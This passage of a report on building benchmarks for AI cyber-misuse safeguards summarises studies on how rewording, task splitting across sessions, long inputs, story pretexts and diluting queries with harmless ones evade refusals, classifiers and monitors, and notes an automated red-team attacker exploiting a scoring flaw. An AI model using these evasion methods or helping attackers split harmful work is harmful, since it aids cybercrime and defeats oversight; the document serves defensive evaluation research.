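Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested how much presentation matters. They wrote two versions of each request: an "intent" that revealed the malicious purpose, and a neutral prompt with the technical details that a working programmer would include. They then ran both on three leading models of the time, alongside 40 hacking prompts from HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, and 100 from CyberSecEval's second release:

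| Model | HarmBench | CyberSecEval 2 | Stated intent | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% |

The figures are the share of requests that each model agreed to answer. The last two columns are the most useful to compare because their underlying tasks match. Between them, GPT-4's rate rose from 68% to 99%. Some of the difference may come from the extra technical detail, which makes a question easier to answer. The sample is also small, at 100 prompts.

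Models that agreed to help did not always help well, and they answered only 33% to 55% of the neutral prompts correctly. Current models are far more capable and have different safeguards, so these rates are out of date. However, the way a request is presented still affects whether models comply. Linder and colleagues found in 2026 that changing only the opening lines of a request could turn a refusal into compliance.

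A set with only openly harmful requests would have made all three models look much safer than they were against someone who asked neutral questions. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that commonly used prompts were too obviously malicious. They also doubted that refusals could solve the problem, because a model that refused every neutral request would fail many honest users.

Even a full column of "yes" entries would not show which styles occur with which tasks. MOCHA has 5,430 prompts with jailbreaks and 3,601 conversations that split a task, so it gets a "yes" in both rows, but none of its conversations combines the two. An analyst can detect such gaps by treating each pair of task and style as a category and calculating coverage over the pairs. Coverage of pairs can never exceed coverage of tasks or styles alone. It can be zero even when both are 100%, as in the invented case of the gang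 that targeted dental clinics.

### Measuring the distance between texts

Software can also compare two collections of prompts without any labels. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) used this method to compare HarmBench and AdvBench, another general set of harmful requests, with 9,089 ordinary queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

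Kaur measured similarity in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to distinctive ones. The second uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A higher score means that the texts are more alike:

| Comparison | TF-IDF | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
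| Attack prompts with ordinary queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The attack prompts resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as closely as they resembled ordinary queries. Two other statistical measures of distance also distinguished the attack prompts from ordinary queries.

The gap is limited evidence against the attack sets, because almost any collection on a narrow subject would resemble itself more than it resembled ordinary queries, which cover everything from recipes to homework. Kaur also concludes that the two attack sets are partly redundant and sample a narrow region of possible attacks. Her distances give this mixed support, because the two sets were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from ordinary queries (0.014 to 0.020).

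Kaur cautions that the study compares attack prompts with ordinary use, so it doesn't measure how closely they resemble real attacks. A set of attack prompts could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still be very similar to what hackers type, which is what its designers want. Measuring that similarity would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knew of no public one. She thinks building one should come before expanding the existing test sets.

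The two sets are also a weak guide to hacking in particular. Young and Moody count only 129 requests for executable code among AdvBench's 520 prompts, and the rest include prompts about fraud, weapons and disinformation.

Ordinary queries are still relevant to cyber misuse, because many real actors sent plain technical questions. These questions probably look much more like a programmer's normal requests than like AdvBench. A test set's distance from ordinary use may therefore be a weakness for covering this part of real misuse, though it may not matter at all for actors who asked openly for malware.

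Kaur also gives an argument that applies to any test set. If a model fails on only one kind of request, and that kind makes up almost none of the test but almost all real misuse, the model will pass the test and still fail in almost all cases of real misuse. A clean result therefore limits the failure rate only for the test's own mix of requests. Applying that limit to real misuse requires a further reason to believe that real misuse has a similar mix.

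AI developers could help measure how closely a public test set matches real misuse without publishing any prompts. They could calculate the embedding distance between the test set and conversations from accounts they have banned, then release only the result. That result would reflect the biases of the developer's detection system. It would also mix differences in task with differences in style, because an embedding can place two requests for the same malware far apart if they are worded differently. An analyst would still need labels on the requests to tell whether task or style caused the distance.

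## Testing safeguards on split, long and multi-session attacks

A test set that leaves out split tasks, long inputs or attacks spread over several sessions gives a misleading score only if safeguards handle these differently from the prompts in the set. Researchers have tested all three since mid-2025, and safeguards usually did worse on them. But models wrote most of the attacks in these experiments, so the results also depend on how closely those attacks resemble the ones in the misuse reports.

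### What an attacker gains by splitting a task

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that tests made of openly harmful questions miss the task splitting described in misuse reports. They also found that some existing tests are too easy, because an attacker who can get the answers from a web search or a weak uncensored model gains nothing by tricking a strong one. Other tests have hard questions that models don't refuse, so a tester can't use them to find out whether an attack gets past a safeguard. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a set about dangerous biological and cyber knowledge.

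The researchers' alternative is Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for generating questions that are both hard and refused:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions to make them more dangerous.
2. Several strong models that are willing to answer must agree on the answer.
3. Claude must refuse the question.
4. Weak models must get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

About 1% of the biology questions passed every step, which left 50. The same method produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

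The misuse rate is the share of these questions that an attacker answers correctly. The attacker's gain, which the researchers call misuse uplift, is the misuse rate with a strong model's help minus the rate that a weak model reaches alone. In the main experiment, the weak model was Qwen2.5-7B. It split each question into smaller ones, sent those to the strong model and worked out a final answer from the replies. These are the misuse rates for the biology questions:

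| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

For the last column, the researchers first trained the weak model on 700 examples of splitting harmless exam questions. Splitting was clearly the better attack on GPT-5 and o3, but jailbreaks did as well or slightly better on the other three. GPT-5 is the most important case for a test designer because it refused nearly all the original questions and resisted most jailbreaks, yet answered 48.3% of the smaller questions. Testing it only with direct questions and jailbreaks would have made it seem much safer than it was.

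The weak model alone scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so GPT-5's help added roughly 25 percentage points. That help added nothing to a stronger local model, the open-weight Qwen3-235B, which scored 73% with or without it, although help from Gemini raised Qwen3-235B's score to 85%. An attacker with a good enough local model may have little reason to split questions of this kind.

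The evidence for hacking is weaker than for biology. Brown and colleagues tested only 15 cybersecurity questions and found a modest gain, partly because models already refused fewer of them. The questions are also multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so they are closer to the 2025 cases in which hackers asked a chatbot for advice than to GTG-1002, in which Claude worked on live systems.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, used tasks that end in a product. They had experts divide two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into steps. They then gave the steps to nine models in three ways, with 20 runs for each combination of model, goal and method:

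| Method | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All steps in one message | 18.7% |
| One step per turn in a single conversation | 26% |
| Each step in a new session with a new agent | 37.4% |

The steps were the same each time, so the difference comes from how the attacker delivered them. Refusals also caused fewer of the failures when the steps were in separate sessions, which suggests the models were less likely to recognise the goal.

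The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5 mini produced a fake login page in 81.7% of its phishing runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never produced one. Using separate sessions made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. The grading was also lenient. A run counted as a success if it earned half the points on a checklist, so a half-finished kit could pass. The model that graded the runs sometimes gave points for the qualities of a page that the tested model never produced, as it did in about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's phishing runs. The increase from one method to the next is therefore more reliable than the rates.

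### Judging each piece by itself

Splitting also makes an attack harder to detect. Brown and colleagues measured this by giving classifiers prompts derived from the refused questions, which counted as harmful, and prompts derived from ordinary WMDP questions, which counted as harmless. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

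Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on pieces of split questions. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the prompts from each attack, which is more help than a real defender would normally get. Its scores rose to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split questions.

Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. The test counts a piece as harmful if it came from a harmful question, even if the piece itself is an ordinary technical question. No classifier given only that piece could reliably distinguish it from the same question asked for a harmless reason. This is a good reason to give safeguards more of the conversation, but doing so creates other problems.

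### Long inputs, conversations and disguised requests

One problem is length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since used the findings in probes that protect the public versions of Gemini.

The training set had 3,175 examples. They were nearly all short, with just 41 attacks that took several turns. The researchers then tested the probes on other kinds of input. Among the classifiers they compared were:

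- an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over every token (word or part of a word) in the input
- the same kind of probe with long inputs added to its training
- a window probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result
- Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, with instructions to classify the prompt

The first five rows show the share of attacks that each one missed, and the rest show the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flagged:

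| Test | Attention probe | With long training inputs | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: long inputs | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: several turns | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: existing jailbreaks | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: automated red teaming | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
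| Flagged: ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged: ordinary long requests | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Flagged: harmless security requests | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The attention probe caught 90% of short attacks and missed nearly 88% of long ones, so a test set of short prompts would have hidden its main weakness. The probe averages over every token, so a harmful request has little effect on the result when the input also contains hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code.

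Training on long inputs fixed this but took 22 times the resources. The window probe achieved nearly the same result with short training data, because text outside the window containing the request can't dilute that window's score. One probe that used the highest score of any single token missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long requests.

Neither change helped much with conversations. The window probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, perhaps because it was trained on so few of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many but wrongly flagged 19.7% of harmless security conversations, compared with 11.5% for the window probe.

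False alarms are a serious constraint because attacks are rare. At the rates in the table, if a service received a million ordinary short requests and 100 short attacks, the window probe would flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend sending the probe's uncertain cases to a larger model. Combining the window probe with Flash gave a lower overall error than either alone, and required sending fewer than 10% of the inputs to Flash. However, the error ranges were wide and mostly overlapped.

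The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. The window probe's overall error was only 2.6%, even though it missed 42.5% of the attacks from automated red teaming. A developer may still have good reasons for this weighting.

The red-teaming attacks were less adaptive than the term implies. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack once, as a story in which the request fit naturally, and another model checked that the target's reply was still harmful. The researchers had first built an attacker that revised its prompts after each failure, but it did not do significantly better than a single rewrite. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

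The automated attacker also exploited a flaw in the scoring system, which counted a missing reply as a success. In early runs, it sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing reply as a failure. A tester who missed the flaw would have filled the attack set with prompts that were useless to a hacker.

The test material differs in how real it is. The ordinary requests include real user traffic from Google products, and cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. Models generated the conversations, which begin innocently and become openly malicious. GTG-1002's separate jobs never had to become openly malicious, so they might be harder for a probe to catch.

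The long inputs were also artificial. The researchers placed a complete harmful request before, after or among large collections of public code. A hacker's long agent session is more likely to contain tool output, saved notes and many small instructions, with no complete harmful request.

Even so, a test set made up mostly of published jailbreaks would have overstated the window probe's performance. The probe did best on existing jailbreaks, which included optimised suffixes, a method that the published misuse cases don't document. It did much worse on stories and conversations, which are closer to the pretexts and split tasks in the misuse reports.

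### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor that reads a whole agent session can correctly flag it as harmful, but too late to prevent the harm. For example, an alert raised after data has been stolen can't bring the data back. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) at the University of Oxford measured this problem in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 agent transcripts.

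For split tasks, the Oxford researchers started with DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset by Chen and colleagues. It has 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 harmless-looking requests and then checked by people, and 583 harmless tasks of a similar form. The researchers made two transcripts from each harmful task, one plain and one with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, for a total of 1,164. Most of the other transcripts concern prompt injection.

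Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the final goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects passwords from the replies, logs in to the company's systems and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. The first alarm counts as timely only if it falls inside the window, so an alarm at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late.

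The researchers let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. These are the results for split tasks when Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, did the monitoring:

| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
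| The agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations that the monitor had first picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

AUC ignores timing because it uses only each transcript's highest suspicion score. A monitor can have an AUC of 0.95 even if every alarm comes at the first message. Here almost all the mistimed alarms were early. The figures in the last column are also inflated, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. When they set the threshold in advance, the monitor in the bottom row raised a timely alarm for 38% of transcripts, an early one for 52% and a late one for 2%, and it missed 8%.

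Whether an early alarm counts as a mistake depends partly on the definition. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined, 18 were responses to preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's passwords. Two came at steps that were already harmful, and one was a clear false alarm. Counting alarms up to four messages early as correct raised the best result from 50% to 63%.

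A developer trying to stop a hacker would probably want an alarm when the agent drafted the phishing email. But penetration testers also draft phishing emails, and the harmless transcripts for this part of the benchmark contain ordinary tasks, so the permitted false-alarm rate of 10% doesn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt legitimate security work. Even for ordinary users, 10% is far too high for most services. When the researchers lowered the limit to 2%, no threshold could meet it for five of the six main Gemma 4 results.

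The benchmark also tests monitors on transcripts in which the agent refuses. The researchers copied harmful transcripts up to the first harmful step, then replaced that step with a refusal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts with most of the models tested. The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged at least 82% with nearly every model, and it usually rated the refusal itself as highly suspicious, apparently because it treated the agent's explanation for refusing as further evidence of a harmful goal. These alarms are unnecessary if the monitor is meant to halt the agent, but many could be useful if it is meant to find accounts for an investigator to review.

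Humans checked the tasks, but the transcripts are synthetic. Gemma 4 wrote every agent message and tool result, with instructions to portray an agent that fails to notice the attack. Claude Opus 5 decided where each harm window opened, and found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful transcripts. A second model labelled 40 transcripts and chose the same message as Claude Opus 5 in 27. The benchmark therefore provides better evidence that AUC hides poor timing than it does about how early a monitor would react to a real hacker.

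### Linking separate sessions

All the steps in the Oxford split tasks appear in one transcript, but GTG-1002 gave its jobs to separate instances of Claude. A monitor checking one instance's session would have covered only part of the attack. A safeguard needs some record of the user's earlier sessions to connect the parts.

A simple way to keep that record is to save the user's most recent queries. Brown and colleagues found that this works when about half the queries belong to an attack. An attacker can defeat it by adding harmless queries until the incriminating ones drop out of the record. The researchers therefore tried saving the 30 most suspicious queries, regardless of age. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then judged the user from all the saved queries together. Its AUC was 0.86, up from 0.71 when it judged prompts one at a time.

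The improvement was largest when attacks were heavily diluted. In one test, only one in 100 of an attacker's queries came from a harmful question, and the researchers set the detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases. When the detector judged queries separately, 1.5% of its flags were correct, compared with 13% when it used the saved queries. Because 87% of the flags were still wrong, a developer could use them to choose accounts for review but not to ban anyone automatically. The paper's table mislabels the 87% as a false positive rate, which would be the share of innocent users flagged.

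Dilution had much less effect in the Oxford benchmark, where the share of harmful transcripts flagged fell by only one to five percentage points when harmless requests were mixed in. But the researchers added at most one harmless request between two harmful ones, and an attacker could easily add many more.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, instead keeps a record of the attack components that the assistant has given each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's output and marks any listed components it finds. Magnet adds these to the user's record and flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of any list. It ignores what users say about their purpose, so a pretext can't directly lower that share. Each component counts only once, even if the user repeats a request.

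The researchers compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash to make their judgements:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

The last figure follows from the combined score the researchers report. Looking across sessions made the greatest difference, since both methods that did so caught far more attacks than the one that didn't. Magnet led the middle method by only three percentage points, which would be about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks.

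A second experiment gave Magnet a clearer advantage. The researchers repeated messages from one session of an attack up to 25 times, which could push the other suspicious messages out of the 20 places. With 25 copies, the share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43% for the middle method and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. The results in between were erratic. With 15 copies, the middle method caught 71% and Magnet 62%, so the experiment supports the general argument more strongly than any precise estimate.

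The share of correct flags would probably be lower at a cybersecurity company. The harmless scenarios in the experiment were public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. Someone who runs phishing exercises for employers would produce the same login pages and emails as a criminal, and Magnet does not take into account any explanation the user gives. The researchers treat stated intent as a separate signal that a developer could add, but they did not test it together with Magnet. Magnet also can't detect an attack that no expert has listed, and the attacks in the experiment covered only two kinds of harm.

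Both groups assume that a developer can connect everything an attacker does to one user. Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts takes time and money and may look suspicious. Their argument is less convincing for attackers who rotate requests among stolen keys, as the hacktivist in GTG-50029 did. The record for any one key would hold only some pieces of the attack, and a detector that picked them up might flag the key's owner. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity through payment details, devices or IP addresses, but they have not yet tested this. Payment details would not help with a stolen key, because they belong to the victim.

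## Choosing the mix and size of a test set

None of the published misuse cases documents an optimised suffix, an encoding or a many-example prompt, the jailbreak styles that academic researchers often study. A test designer still has to decide whether to include these styles, and each prompt that uses one leaves fewer for the pretexts and split tasks that real hackers have used.

### Reasons to keep academic jailbreak styles

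One argument for keeping them is that hackers use the easiest method that works and switch to another once a developer blocks it. Google's early findings give this some support. In January 2025, Google found that most attempts to jailbreak Gemini were low-effort copies of publicly posted prompts, Android Authority reported. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, state-sponsored groups largely failed to get past the safeguards at that time. By November 2025, Google described actors who posed as students, researchers or competitors in hacking contests, and some of these pretexts worked.

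Hackers therefore do copy published jailbreaks, and copying one takes almost no effort even if the original took a researcher weeks to develop. But the requests in the later cases are more plausible, not more technical. The two reports may also describe different people, so they don't prove that anyone switched methods after a failure.

A blocked hacker can also switch models. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a summary of Google's November 2026 report, describes underground shops that route customers' requests through stolen accounts. Prices range from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, and sellers also offer models with their safeguards disabled. Someone who can buy help this cheaply has little reason to build an elaborate jailbreak unless they need the strongest model. GTG-50020, for example, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Unusual jailbreaks are therefore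 most worth testing on a developer's most capable models.

Another argument is that misuse reports lag behind what hackers are doing. Google's September 2026 report covered activity from April to June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. At that point, Google had not seen hackers run a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, but ten weeks later it described one. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the program, called exploit_agent, could find flaws, develop exploits and use them without a person directing each step. It did this partly by comparing software before and after a security patch, which reveals what the patch fixed.

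The lag is a good reason to test attacks before they appear in a report, but it doesn't show which attacks to test. Google's two reports differed mainly in the amount of human involvement. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale. Testing long automated sessions would have prepared a developer for that change better than testing more suffixes or encodings.

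Safeguards also have to withstand attackers who are more skilled than any in the record of real misuse. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. That result is a reason to test more with attackers who can react to a safeguard than with a list of old jailbreaks.

### Reasons to cut them

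Testers spend part of a limited budget on academic attacks, partly out of habit. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that the most reused dataset was AdvBench, which dates from 2023.

Elaborate jailbreaks may also add less than they appear to. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model, 50 times each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The five-point gap is only approximate because the two studies used different judges and the 2026 study used a setting that makes replies unusually random. Even so, repeating a plain request is an easy check to run before trying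 sophisticated jailbreaks.

Hackers can also automate repeated requests to a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits.

Another objection to academic jailbreaks is that a defence can score well on them merely by recognising odd-looking text. Fomin tested a closely related problem by training probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising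 the source.

Removing suffixes and encodings wouldn't solve this problem. Any collection has a recognisable style, even a thousand consultant stories written by one model, and a probe can learn that style too. A designer can reduce the risk by using several sources and giving harmful and harmless prompts the same format.

A designer with a fixed budget should cut academic jailbreaks first, mainly because they take space from plausible pretexts and split tasks. Safeguards that handled published jailbreaks well often missed attacks in stories, conversations and separate sessions, which are closer to what hackers do. A few academic jailbreaks are still worth keeping, because they take little effort to rerun and can reveal when an old weakness has returned.

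### Four parts with separate scores

A test set with four parts can include all these attacks without the results for one kind hiding those for another. The parts are observed tactics, variations on them, worst-case attacks and matched legitimate requests.

To test tactics seen in real misuse, the designer rebuilds cases from misuse reports, including any pretext, saved instructions and earlier steps in the session. Each tactic's share in Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts can guide how many prompts it gets, allowing for uneven detection. When the requests look ordinary, the tester should run the whole session and count a pass if a monitor flags it early enough to prevent harm.

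Variations change one feature of an observed case at a time, such as the pretext, the language or the number of steps. They should include the kinds of changes real actors made after a refusal. For example, the operator in the Central African influence operation wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. If a model refuses the original request but helps with a variation, it has probably learned to recognise the wording rather than the harm. Kaur recommends publishing how consistent a model's results are across rewordings.

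Worst-case attacks come from skilled people and automated attackers that can adapt to each reply. They need a large budget because they are meant to show what a determined attacker could achieve. The few academic jailbreaks belong in this part of the test set.

Legitimate requests match the harmful ones in subject, length and format, but come from people with a good reason to ask. Some should come from simulated accounts with verified access, like those in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

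Each part needs its own score, because an average can conceal a serious decline. In this invented example, an error means harmful help in the first three rows and a needless refusal in the fourth:

| Part | Prompts | Errors before an update | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed tactics | 1,200 | 24 (2%) | 60 (5%) |
| Variations | 900 | 36 (4%) | 36 (4%) |
| Worst-case attacks | 300 | 30 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
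| Legitimate requests | 600 | 30 (5%) | 24 (4%) |
| Whole set | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 120 (4%) |

The average stays at 4%, although the model now fails on more than twice as many observed attacks. The developer should set a pass mark for each part before running the test. Kaur recommends fixing such rules in advance so that nobody can choose a more flattering standard after seeing the results.

The developer should also hold back some real cases from the people who train the safeguards. These should be whole operations, such as everything based on GTG-50029, rather than random prompts, because prompts based on the same operation share details and wording. Fomin found on six datasets that a probe's accuracy was between 1 and 25 percentage points higher when it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset than when it had never seen that dataset. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep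 held-back sets under controlled access, which would also stop developers from training on them.

### How many prompts each part needs

A model can pass a small test by luck. If it fails on a share *p* of attacks, its chance of passing all *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur calls a clean result from such a model false certification. With a 1% failure rate, a test needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of false certification below 5%. With a 0.1% failure rate, it needs 2,995.

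The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, solving (1 − *p*)^520 = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.57%. The tester can then be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in 174 requests of the kind tested.

These figures hold only if each prompt provides independent evidence, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means the results within a group are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same. For groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the effective number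 of prompts is 29% of the original.

Suppose the 3,000-prompt set above consists of such groups, except in the worst-case part. There, each group of 25 prompts comes from one campaign by an adaptive attacker. Kaur counts a campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker bases each prompt on the earlier replies. The 300 worst-case prompts are therefore only 12 trials:

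| Part | Prompts | Effective number of trials | Upper limit on the error rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed tactics | 1,200 | 353 | 0.8% |
| Variations | 900 | 265 | 1.1% |
| Worst-case attacks | 300 | 12 | 22% |
| Legitimate requests | 600 | 176 | 1.7% |

The limits for grouped prompts are approximate. For published results, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the similarity within groups directly.

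No part of the 3,000-prompt set is close to large enough to rule out a 0.1% failure rate. With this much grouping, a single part would need about 10,200 prompts. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 effective trials, and only the observed part has that many. Moving five groups from the observed part to the variations would leave the observed part with about 316 effective trials and give the variations about 301, so both would have enough.

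Using more tasks with fewer versions of each would help much more. If the 1,200 observed prompts covered 240 tasks in five versions each, instead of 48 tasks in 25 versions, and the correlation stayed at 0.1, the design effect would fall to 1.4. This part of the test set would then have 857 effective trials, and a result with no failures would put an upper bound of 0.35% on the failure rate.

Rare tactics need a minimum number of prompts. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of Anthropic's observations, so a proportional split would give it only 8 of the 1,200 prompts. Even if those 8 were independent and none produced a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. The designer could instead give each of the 14 tactics in the study at least 60 prompts and divide the remaining 360 according to the observed shares. The tester would then weight each tactic's failure rate by its observed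 share when calculating the score for the whole part, so the extra prompts wouldn't give lateral movement too much influence. Its failure rate should also be reported separately, because with a weight of 0.7% it would barely affect the overall score.

In the worst-case part, adding prompts to the same 12 campaigns wouldn't lower the 22% limit. The tester would need more campaigns, each started from scratch by a different person or a new run of the software. Hundreds of skilled campaigns would be expensive, but a few can still be informative if the attackers reliably tell weak safeguards from strong ones.

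Suppose a red team breaks unsafe models in 90% of campaigns and acceptably safe models in 10%. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one (90% compared with 10%). If the red team broke safe models in 85% of campaigns, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely against a safe model (15% compared with 10%), so the tester would learn much less from it. Kaur recommends measuring the red team's success rate against a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. The rate against safe models is harder to measure because the tester first needs a model known to be acceptably safe.

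Legitimate requests raise a slightly different problem, because the model will almost certainly refuse some of them needlessly. If it refused 30 of 600 independent requests, the tester would report a refusal rate of 5%, give or take about 1.7 percentage points. If the requests were grouped instead, the margin would widen to about 3.2 points.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The invented set could support a claim that a model rarely fails on observed attacks, but it is too small to show reliably that the next model fails half as often.

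### Why success rates from different sets don't compare

A larger sample can't make two different measurements comparable. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they describe comparable things and the tests measure them accurately.

A common mistake is to compare attacks that had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first took the best of 392 replies to each prompt, while the second had only one reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%. The difference in tries could therefore explain much of the gap.

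The prompts may also differ in how harmful they are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from another older set that were supposed to ask for political activity banned by OpenAI. They judged only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A high success rate on those prompts would be weak evidence that a model was unsafe.

Judges can create a difference even when the prompts and the number of tries are identical. If *α* is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be:

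(share of real successes the judge recognises × *α*) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − *α*))

Suppose attacks succeed against two models half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it counts 90% and 30% as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

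Wan and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when they gave the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models to eight commonly used judges. Measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the judges, while a human reader's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. One judge rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama-3. Another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person, so they are useful for comparison but not definitive.

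A tester should check the judge against human labels for each model and each part of the set, because a judge that recognises complete malware may do poorly on a harmless-looking piece of a split task. Comparisons between models should use the same prompts, number of attempts and scoring rules. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra and the 5.4% attack success rate for Fable 5 come from different tests, so they can't show which model is safer.

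### Revising the set after each misuse report

Developers already use misuse investigations to change their safeguards. Besides expanding its classifiers and probes after the 832-account study, Anthropic is developing ways to detect patterns that ATT&CK doesn't describe well, Guru and colleagues report:

- a model carrying out many steps without a person
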